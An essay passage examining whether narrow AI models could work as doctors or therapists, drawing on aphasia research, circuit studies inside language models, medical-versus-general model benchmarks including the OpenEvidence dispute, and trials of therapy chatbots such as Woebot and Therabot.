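Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task requires. To find that out, researchers study people with *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) describes a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, which found that people who had lost much of their grammar to severe agrammatic aphasia could still do arithmetic with a nested structure. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning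 models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites similar evidence for logic from a 2026 study by Kean and colleagues.

*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed much of the language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 out of 60 and P.R. named two. Both could still understand events presented without words, so the researchers concluded that the network helps with this task but is not essential.

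Not everyone with aphasia keeps these abilities. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* reports that a high proportion have substantial trouble with numbers. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews a series of studies by Baldo and co-workers in which stroke patients with worse language also did worse on non-verbal puzzles, especially those that required working out relations rather than matching patterns.

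A stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas that do different jobs, so language and reasoning problems could occur together without either causing the other. Even one person who reasons well without language is more informative, because that suggests reasoning does not need language. But *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the well-known patients whose reasoning was spared still understood single words. In its own studies, people who had lost this ability also reasoned badly, perhaps because they could no longer talk to themselves silently. S.A. and P.R. had kept it, since both did well at matching words to pictures. The spared cases are therefore good evidence that reasoning does not need grammar, but weaker evidence that it does not need words.

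The more important problem for AI doctors is that evidence from aphasia shows whether reasoning survives the loss of language, while step 3 concerns whether good conversation could survive without broad knowledge and reasoning. A person with aphasia who can solve equations still cannot take a medical history. *Seeing inferences*, a brain study of people making simple deductions from what they saw, suggests that language depends on logical processes more than researchers generally recognise. If so, losing reasoning might harm language more than aphasia harms reasoning.

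An adult with aphasia from a stroke learned arithmetic long before it, when their language was intact. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) uses this point to caution against reading too much into separate brain areas, since two abilities can rely on different areas in an adult and still have developed together.

### Good grammar and good conversation

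Fedorenko uses the word "language" more narrowly than most people who say that an AI doctor has to understand language, and this causes much of the confusion. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) distinguish *formal competence*, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional competence*, the ability to understand and use language in the world. Functional competence draws on abilities outside the language network.

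Hanna and colleagues list four parts of functional competence. All four appear in the remark of the woman who takes her water pills "every day except Sunday, church is two hours":

| Competence | What it covers | What the remark requires |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Grammar, word forms and word meanings | "Except Sunday" limits "every day" |
| Functional: world knowledge | Facts and common sense | Many churches hold services on Sunday mornings |
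| Functional: situation modelling | Keeping track of what is going on | She would normally take the pill shortly before the service |
| Functional: social reasoning | What people mean, want and feel | She skips the pill on purpose, to avoid embarrassment |
| Functional: formal reasoning | Mathematics and logic | She misses one dose in seven |

An AI doctor needs formal competence, but that is only a small part of what it needs. The small TinyStories model that muddled the story of Lucy and the park ranger wrote well-formed sentences, and an AI doctor with the same balance of abilities would be fluent but dangerous. So even if language and thought are as cleanly separated in the brain as Fedorenko believes, that does not help someone who wants to build a narrow AI doctor. The separation suggests that grammar might be separable from other abilities, but a doctor needs many of those abilities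 too.

The divisions within functional competence matter more. A therapist needs a lot of social reasoning but hardly any algebra. If these abilities are separate in language models, as they seem to be in the brain, a developer could perhaps keep the social reasoning and drop the algebra.

### Looking for the same divisions inside models

Researchers can test this by finding a model's *circuit* for a task, a small set of internal connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on that task. For subject–verb agreement, they give the model "The keys on the cabinet", which needs "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is", then find the connections whose activity switches the answer from one verb to the other.

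Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Two formal circuits typically shared only 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional circuit. The models therefore had no obvious equivalent of the brain's language network, which handles grammar and word meanings together. The division between formal and functional tasks was clearer when the team tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, while circuits from the opposite group recovered 1% to 5%.

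Kisako and colleagues found that five models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit to spell out a sum without calculating it. They also gave the models two tasks that should have been as alike as possible, which were finding the structure of a short sentence and finding which part of a sum to calculate first. The circuit for one task could not do the other.

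Han and colleagues used larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks of four kinds. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. They then interfered with those neurons while the model worked on a different task:

| Neurons important for | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language (grammar and word meanings) | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
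| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When the researchers disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences that reached the wrong conclusions. Disrupting the language neurons produced bad grammar but left the reasoning largely intact. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other.

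These are impressive results, and they are compatible with the high correlations between test scores, because a developer can improve several separate parts of a model at once. But the method makes the parts look more independent than they are. Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance from two versions of the same problem, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16:

importance = (activity on the first version − activity on the second) × (the neuron's effect on the answer).

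A neuron that helps the model identify an addition problem would behave the same way both times, so the method would score its importance as zero even if the model could not add without it. The method finds the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and can miss components that many tasks share. Hanna and colleagues did find some shared components, a "backbone" that ran through every layer and belonged to every circuit. A developer who kept only the neurons for social reasoning would therefore not get a working AI therapist.

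Removing an unwanted ability looks more promising, but it depends on which abilities overlap. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models use related mechanisms to work out what a speaker implies and to reason about other minds. An AI doctor needs both abilities, so a developer would not have to separate them. But in Han and colleagues' models, as in the brain, programming shares more with arithmetic and logic than with other kinds of task, so cutting programming out of a medical model might also damage its ability to calculate a dose.

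## Medical models compared with general ones

Most developers of medical AI have added medicine to a general model rather than trying to remove other subjects from it. Researchers have tested these medical models far more often than AI tutors or therapists. The tests show what specialisation adds. They could also provide evidence against step 3, if a model trained only on medicine did as well as a general one.

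"Medical AI" can refer to narrow models, specialised models, or products that combine a language model with a search engine and a collection of trusted medical sources. If a specialised model outperformed a general one, that would not be evidence against step 3, because the specialised model started out as a general one. Better performance by a product would be evidence against it only if the language model inside the product were narrow.

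### Learning from biomedical text alone

The best-known narrow model is PubMedBERT, which Gu and colleagues described in 2021. It has the same design as Google's BERT but was trained only on biomedical papers. Until then, researchers had usually made biomedical models by continuing BERT's training on such papers. Gu and colleagues skipped the general training and got better results on biomedical tasks.

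Vocabulary was probably part of the reason. Language models divide text into pieces, and BERT splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four. A vocabulary drawn from biomedical papers keeps the word whole. So although general pretraining can help a medical model, it can also hurt it.

But models like PubMedBERT label and classify text, for instance by finding drug names in an abstract, and do not hold conversations. Specialists write abstracts for other specialists, so the language is close to the sublanguage that Kittredge described, where one would expect a narrow model to do well. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) cites similar findings for several models that do generate text, but these models also learned from technical writing.

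According to Jeong and colleagues, whenever someone releases a better general model, someone else soon releases a medical version of it, which is much less work than starting from scratch. As a result, few narrow models still compete, and the medical models in the main 2026 comparisons all started out as general ones.

### Adding medicine to a general model

By 2024 many of these medical versions existed, and their developers usually reported that the extra training had helped. Jeong and colleagues suspected that the comparisons were unfair. Some developers had compared their model with a general model of a different design, and most had used the same prompt for every model, although a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse.

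One study compared seven medical language models with the exact general models their developers had started from, so the two models in each pair differed only in medical training.

1. For each model and each set of medical exam questions, the researchers tried up to 110 prompts, combining 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples.
2. They kept the prompt that worked best for that model on a separate batch of questions.
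3. They ran both models of a pair on the test questions, each with its own best prompt.
4. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times to see how far the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and called it a tie if the range of plausible differences included zero.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only one of the seven, BioMistral-7B, improved consistently on its base model, which was fairly poor. Using a single prompt for all models and ignoring chance made medical training look considerably better than it was.

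One explanation is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same material. Most of the medical versions had extra training on papers and clinical guidelines, many of which may have been in the large part of the web used for pretraining. If so, both models in each pair had plenty of medical knowledge, and the result is weak evidence about whether that knowledge matters.

The newest medical models do better against their base models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and gave each a win rate, which reflects how often it beat the other models. On the 19 benchmarks with answers a program can check, MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open Gemma models, scored higher than plain Gemma at both sizes tested. Baichuan-M2 scored 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base model, but it was also trained in step-by-step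 reasoning, unlike the base model, so its medical training may not explain the whole gain. The larger Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base model on these benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603) but well above it on open-ended questions (0.568 against 0.516).

A fourth comparison is unclear. The text of *Medmarks* reports that a model called AntAngelMed improved on its base model's score, from 0.517 to 0.552, but a table in the same paper shows almost no improvement, from 0.487 to 0.489.

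Warner and colleagues also used the same prompts for all models on a given benchmark, a practice that Jeong and colleagues had found exaggerates the benefits of medical training. Some of the gains might shrink if the prompt were chosen separately for each model. But the gains are probably at least partly real, since they appear on most of the benchmarks and developers have become better at medical training since 2024. The two studies disagree less about whether medical training works than it might seem.

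### How much depends on size

Gemma and MedGemma both come in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, so the effect of medical training can be compared with the effect of using a bigger model. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested all four models on 1,089 difficult published cases with 3,760 medical images. The models received each case in stages, over five or six turns on average, and had to revise their diagnoses as new findings arrived. A completely correct diagnosis scored 2 and a partly correct one scored 1.

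| Test | Size | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gain from medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues (win rate) | 4 billion | 0.321 | 0.378 | 0.057 |
| Warner and colleagues (win rate) | 27 billion | 0.461 | 0.502 | 0.041 |
| Yang and colleagues (score from 0 to 2) | 4 billion | 0.435 | 0.485 | 0.050 |
| Yang and colleagues (score from 0 to 2) | 27 billion | 0.591 | 0.606 | 0.015 |

In both tests, medical training helped the small model more than the large one. The larger MedGemma had no advantage over Gemma in radiology, neurology or kidney medicine, and radiology made up 62% of the cases. It got 6.6% of all diagnoses completely right and Gemma got 5.8%, a difference of about nine cases.

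Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised plain Gemma's score by 0.140 in one test and 0.156 in the other, roughly two and a half to three times the gain from medical training in the small model. GPT-5, a general model that is presumably much larger, got 34% of the diagnoses completely right.

This pattern makes sense if a small model can retain only part of its training data, so focusing it on medicine helps, while a larger model can retain the medical material anyway. It suggests that specialisation is mainly a way to save money and computing power, which matters to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines so that patient records stay there. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which presents MedGemma, reports that the most expensive model in its comparisons cost 500 times as much to run as MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version.

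The MedGemma paper also reports only minor losses against Gemma on tests of general ability, so MedGemma is a clear case of a specialised model that is still general. Its developers wanted this because they expected clinical work to require non-medical skills too.

### Medical models against the strongest general ones

A clinic choosing an assistant needs to know which available model is best, and the answer is usually a large general one. People often confuse this with the question of what medical training adds, which is answered by comparing a medical model with the model it came from. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, but notes that they were also smaller, older or built differently, so their scores are no evidence that medical training fails.

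The same caution applies to Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, who tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases in English and Chinese. The cases came from online medical communities where verified doctors had replied, and the researchers add new ones every week so that models cannot have read them in training. For each case, a program turned the doctor's advice into a list of criteria with points attached, including negative points for harmful advice. The score is

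score = (points for all criteria the answer meets, including negative ones) / (all positive points available),

with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose that a case offers 10 points for recommending an urgent blood test, 6 for asking about other medicines and 4 for a clear explanation, and takes away 8 for suggesting a drug that the patient must avoid. An answer that recommends the test and explains it clearly, but also suggests the drug, gets (10 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 30%.

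GPT-5.2 scored highest, at only 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 38.5%. The medical model Baichuan-M3 scored 25.6%, well behind the two GPT models but ahead of two other general models, Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). MedGemma 27B, another medical model, scored 5.9%, roughly the same as Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yan and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that general models consistently beat medical ones. Medical training seems to help a good deal for the resources it takes, though not enough to match the best general models.

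The low scores are partly due to strict criteria, under which a good answer can lose points for differing from the original doctor's. GPT-4.1 also did the grading, which may have favoured other OpenAI models. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with those of two doctors who checked 50 cases, compared with 0.26 for a model asked for a single overall judgement, but it could still have made a fair number of mistakes.

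Yan and colleagues examined the worst 100 answers from each of the leading models. Between 35% and 48% of the errors came from failing to fit medical knowledge to the patient, for instance by overlooking another illness or a drug the patient could not take. Another 22% to 32% came from applying a general guideline too broadly. Missing knowledge and invented facts were seldom the cause. The shares are approximate because GPT-4.1 sorted the errors.

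This supports step 2 less than it first seems to. The cases of the bus driver and the woman with the water pills required understanding a patient's circumstances, but the overlooked circumstances that Yan and colleagues describe were medical, such as a second illness. Their software had also reduced each discussion to its clinical facts before any model saw it, and might well have removed a remark that church lasts two hours. The test shows that models have trouble combining facts about a patient, but it provides little evidence about how they handle facts from outside medicine.

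Multiple-choice exams can hide this weakness. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with answer choices, usually about four, and then without any. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. With choices, MedGemma 27B beat two much larger general models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, on the US licensing questions. But across the whole set, the two MedGemma models had the largest drops in accuracy when the choices were removed, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. The next largest drop was 36.8 points, and the order was different on one of the question sets.

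Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the answer choices, but two models from one developer are thin evidence. Some exam questions also cannot be answered fairly without the choices, because they ask which of several acceptable treatments is best. Still, patients do not offer four possible diagnoses, so a medical model's exam score may be a poor guide to its usefulness in a consultation.

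### The dispute over OpenEvidence

The comparison that attracted the most attention in 2026 involved two products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which are assistants for doctors. Both rely heavily on *retrieval*. When a doctor asks a question, the software searches medical literature or reference articles for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. The model can use a guideline from last month even if its training ended a year ago.

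Retrieval often helps, especially when a model lacks the needed knowledge. Yan and colleagues gave six models access to medical sources for cases from January 2026, and all six improved. The small Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2 only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Retrieval can also mislead a model if the search finds the wrong passage.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two products with general models. The first version, from December 2025, used MedQA, a public set of US licensing exam questions, and HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with scoring criteria that OpenAI had developed with doctors. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and GPT-5 scored highest. The reviewers at *Nature Medicine* objected that OpenAI had made the top-scoring model, the grader and one of the benchmarks,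 and that the general models had probably seen the public questions during training. One reviewer wanted doctors to judge the answers without knowing which system had written them.

The version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 used newer general models, a panel of three models from different companies to grade HealthBench, and a third test with human judges. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores on the two public benchmarks, and the journal's *Peer Review File* gives those from the doctors:

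| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' ratings (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The MedQA comparison may be unfair, though the table does not show why. The researchers apparently kept the two products' old exam answers but replaced the general models with ones from February 2026, and software of this kind can change a lot in a few months. The products' MedQA scores are exactly the same as in the December version, and the *Peer Review File* records that the researchers used OpenEvidence in September 2025 and again in February 2026.

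The doctors' ratings are stronger evidence, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat them as the main result at a reviewer's urging. They took 100 questions that clinicians at the NYU Langone hospitals had typed into an internal version of GPT during ordinary work, and had six systems answer them. Three doctors from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system wrote it. All 12 rated the general models higher on average than the two medical products, although they often differed by a point on the same answer. Google's AI search summaries, also among the six systems, scored 3.27, about the same as the medical products. The systems did not differ detectably in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up.

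OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, and much of its weakness was in how it wrote. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the three general models and OpenEvidence refused between 1% and 3%. Such refusals are predictable in a product with a limited scope, and reasonable if the questions were outside its purpose.

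### The opposite result

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the reverse. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. For each question, a doctor from the relevant specialty compared answers from two systems side by side without knowing which was which. The measure was the win difference,

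(wins − losses) / all comparisons,

which runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, how easy the answer was to check and, by the widest margin, the quality of its sources.

The 24.7-point lead comes from doctors' comparisons of answers and does not mean that OpenEvidence was right 24.7% more often. Against GPT-5.5, for example, the doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, and the two about equal in the other 40% or so. A rating of "somewhat better" counted as a win. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better", the lead in accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

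The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions | 100, typed into a hospital's version of GPT | 620, typed into OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 doctors, with no reported matching by specialty | 149 doctors, matched by specialty |
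| Scoring | One answer at a time, including clarity | Two answers side by side, including sources and ease of checking |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through its website | Through a direct connection, with all answers displayed alike |
| OpenEvidence's role | None | Supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors |

The choice of general models cannot explain much of the reversal, because the doctors ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first in one study, but it did worse than OpenEvidence in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but people outside the company can't easily tell because it has no version numbers.

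Each study drew its questions from an area suited to one kind of model. Doctors who have both tools probably choose between them, perhaps according to what each does well. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a dose, and a general model for difficult cases. If many doctors do the same, both studies could be right about their own questions.

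The scoring method must matter as well as the source of the questions. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison with 187 questions from HealthBench, the collection on which Vishwanath and colleagues had found OpenEvidence far behind, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, by 14.1 points. A panel of models checking answers against a list of criteria gives credit for covering the items on the list. A cardiologist comparing two answers about the heart can notice which one is subtly wrong, but may also prefer one just because it reads like a medical reference.

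The results also depended on which qualities each study rated. Vishwanath and colleagues rated clarity, where OpenEvidence was weakest, but not sources. Feng and colleagues left out clarity and rated sources, where OpenEvidence was strongest. They also gave every answer the same layout, which may have made OpenEvidence's answers easier to read than they were on its website.

OpenEvidence's role in the second study deserves some suspicion. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 of them (1.2%) completed the survey. Slightly more than half had OpenEvidence accounts, and people used to its style might recognise or prefer it even with the names hidden. But none of the researchers worked for the company, and the one who did the statistics chose the method in advance and did not know which system was which. OpenEvidence also led by 22.6 points on accuracy among doctors without an account.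 The researchers have published their questions, answers and ratings, so others can check them, whereas the full set of 100 hospital questions is not public.

According to Spichak, OpenEvidence called for the first study's retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company says the researchers had asked for access to its software to help build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the team had disclosed the relevant interests and stood by the results. The December version of the paper lists his consulting for Google, whose model the doctors later rated highest.

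Neither study settles which product is better. The second study had more doctors, and they were better matched to the questions. I would find the HealthBench result informative even if I didn't trust OpenEvidence.

Its larger sample also makes it the better guide to how specialists judge short reference answers, but repeating the study without the company's involvement would be more useful than arguing further about either paper.

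### What the products run on

If OpenEvidence is better than the strongest general models at answering doctors' questions, that would count against step 3 only if the language model inside it were narrow. The company has not published enough to establish whether it is, and Vishwanath and colleagues call the design of both products unknown. One of their reviewers described both as language models at their core. A search engine can supply a guideline, but the model still has to understand the question, read the guideline and write the answer, and the cheapest way to get a model that does this well is to start from a general one. No published evidence suggests that OpenEvidence was built differently.

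Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, which does not require a narrow model. Other work supports this. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that changed only how researchers prompted a general model. Medprompt chose relevant worked examples, had the model reason in steps and combined several attempts. With it, the general model matched or beat models with special medical training on standard benchmarks. In *GastroGPT*, experts gave a customised gastroenterology assistant 8.1 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. The study used only ten cases, and those general models are long out of date, but the result shows how much tailoring can add to a product.

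The better results of general models do not prove step 3 either. GPT-5.2 beats MedGemma, but both had broad pretraining, and MedGemma is smaller. The comparison lacks a large conversational model trained only on medical text, which few developers have had a commercial reason to build since PubMedBERT. Such a model might do badly or surprisingly well on the questions in these studies.

Those questions are unusually well suited to narrow systems. One example Feng and colleagues give is what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. A doctor wrote that question in medical language for a single purpose, to query a medical reference tool, so it meets most of Kittredge's conditions for a sublanguage. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions from the middle of a conversation. A narrow model that answered all 620 questions perfectly would be a useful reference for doctors, but it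 might still be unable to explain why a patient skips her water pills on Sundays.

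## Trials of therapy chatbots and medical assistants

The doctors in those studies typed one question and read one answer. Patients and therapy clients talk for longer, so trials with them can test step 1, including its weaker version, that a service loses most of its value without free conversation. Researchers have rarely compared scripted chatbots directly with programs that write their own replies. Most trials have compared a program with a waiting list, a book or ordinary care. These comparisons can show that the program helps, but not that free conversation is the reason.

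### How a script delivers therapy

Woebot was probably the best-known scripted therapy chatbot. It offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice the thoughts that come with low mood or anxiety, check them against the facts, and change habits that make things worse. According to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, most sessions lasted five to ten minutes. They usually began with a question about mood, then moved to a guided exercise, sometimes with a short lesson or video.

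Suppose a user is low because a friend hasn't answered her messages. One of Woebot's main exercises would go roughly like this:

1. The program asks how she feels and classifies her answer as a good or bad mood.
2. It asks what is wrong, matches her reply to a type of problem, and checks with her that the match is right.
3. It asks for the negative thought. She writes, "She's sick of me."
4. It asks which common thinking error the thought contains. She chooses "mind reading", which means assuming you know what somebody else thinks.
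5. It asks for a fairer version of the thought. She writes that her friend started a new job on Monday.

Programmers can write the last three questions in advance because they are the same for almost any worry. The program needs no information about friendship or new jobs, because the user supplies the facts and judges them herself. The client whose brother had made partner could do this exercise even if Woebot had no information about law firms. So even if understanding a client can require knowledge from any field (step 2), a program may be able to help her without much understanding.

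*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes a trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot with 70 people aged 18 to 28, recruited through a university social media site. The researchers gave 34 of them Woebot for two weeks and directed the rest to a self-help e-book. Depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group than in the e-book group, while anxiety did not differ between the groups, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

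This trial compared scripted conversation with no conversation, so it is evidence only against the literal reading of step 1. It was small and short, the participants knew which treatment they had, and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. But *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports a second favorable trial, in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression no less than a CBT group led by a clinician. The review could not give an effect size.

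### Two versions of Woebot

The company itself ran the closest thing to a direct test of step 1. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks in 2023. One version was scripted, and the other was *generative*, meaning that a language model wrote its replies, in this case text-davinci-003, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI.

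| | Generative | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the program after two weeks (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Times the program described the user's problem correctly, as judged by the user | 98% | 69% |
| Sessions per person | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |

The generative version was much better at understanding people. The scripted one misdescribed nearly a third of its users' problems, yet they were just as satisfied and felt just as close to it. They may not have known which version they had, since only 34% of them identified it correctly, compared with 66% of the generative group. If everyone guessed, about two-thirds of each group believed they were talking to the generative version.

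This is weaker evidence against step 1 than it seems, because Campellone and colleagues did not measure symptoms and the generative version didn't converse freely. It took people through the same exercises as the scripted one. A classifier checked every message and steered the user back if it was off topic, and a further set of rules checked every reply. In effect, the trial compared two ways of wording and interpreting the steps of a script.

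These restrictions worked well. The team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no diagnoses, medical advice or answers to unrelated questions. The worst reply the team describes went to a user who had said only that they felt "hungover". The program answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

### Pooling the trials

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many trials, so it can compare scripted and generative chatbots even if no single trial tested both. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) combined nine studies of scripted chatbots and six of generative ones. They expressed each benefit as *g*, the difference between the chatbot group and its comparison group in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.27 means the average chatbot user ended up better off than about 60% of the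 comparison group.

| Symptoms | Chatbot | Studies | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Scripted | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression | Generative | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety | Scripted | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety | Generative | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

The difference between scripted and generative chatbots was not statistically significant for either depression or anxiety, and the intervals for generative chatbots run from substantial harm to a very large benefit. The comparison is also indirect, because the studies differed in their participants, their length and what the comparison group received. If the middle estimates were right, scripted chatbots would provide about two-thirds of the benefit of generative ones for depression and about a fifth for anxiety. The weaker version of step 1 would then be false for depression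 and true for anxiety.

Other reviews also found few trials of generative chatbots. Many of the chatbots they cover are *retrieval-based*, meaning they use machine learning to choose the best reply from a stored set. These chatbots interpret what people type more flexibly than a simple decision tree does, but are still scripted in the sense used here. Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, found 15 trials of CBT chatbots, 13 of which used only retrieval. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found ten, eight of which used retrieval. They repeated their search in August 2026 and found no further trials that met their criteria.

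*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of chatbots for adolescents and young adults, found that retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression, while simpler rule-based ones had a smaller effect. The effect of generative chatbots may have been large, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Interpreting people's messages better might therefore help even when the replies are fixed, though a comparison across separate trials can only suggest this.

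Scripted chatbots appear to be less effective than ordinary therapy. Hang and colleagues estimate an effect size of 0.36 for CBT chatbots on depression and cite an estimate of 0.79 for CBT in general, which leaves plenty of room for a better program. It is also unclear how much the conversation itself contributes to the chatbots' benefit. In Du and colleagues' analysis, scripted chatbots beat no treatment for depression, but their advantage over self-help books (0.24) could easily have been due to chance.

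The trials so far are far too small to settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each group. That is 400 per group if free conversation adds 0.2, and 1,600 if it adds 0.1. The two Woebot groups had about 80 people each. Even if Campellone and colleagues had measured depression, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.45, which is as large as Woebot's whole advantage over the e-book in 2017.

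Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the reporter Aguilar (2025) that this was because meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorisation was costly and difficult. This had been a problem even before the company began trying to add generative AI. Darcy is not a neutral source on her own company's closure, but nothing in her account suggests that the scripted exercises had stopped working.

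### Therabot and ChatGPT

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed using training material based on established psychotherapy practice. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned the participants to use Therabot or to join a waiting list.

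Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These figures describe only the change among users, and some people on a waiting list get better too. The effect sizes were still between 0.63 and 0.90, according to *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*.

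These effects are larger than Woebot's 0.44, but the difference is little evidence that free conversation works better than a script. Woebot's participants were students who reported some symptoms, while Therabot's had more serious conditions and so more room to improve. Therabot was also compared with a waiting list, which is easier to beat than the self-help book used in the Woebot trial. The Therabot trial shows that a generative chatbot can help people who are quite unwell, at least while staff are monitoring, but it didn't test how a scripted chatbot would have done with the same people.

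Hang and colleagues list one earlier, slightly larger trial of a generative chatbot. It tested the Chinese chatbot Emohaa on 247 people, again using a waiting list for comparison.

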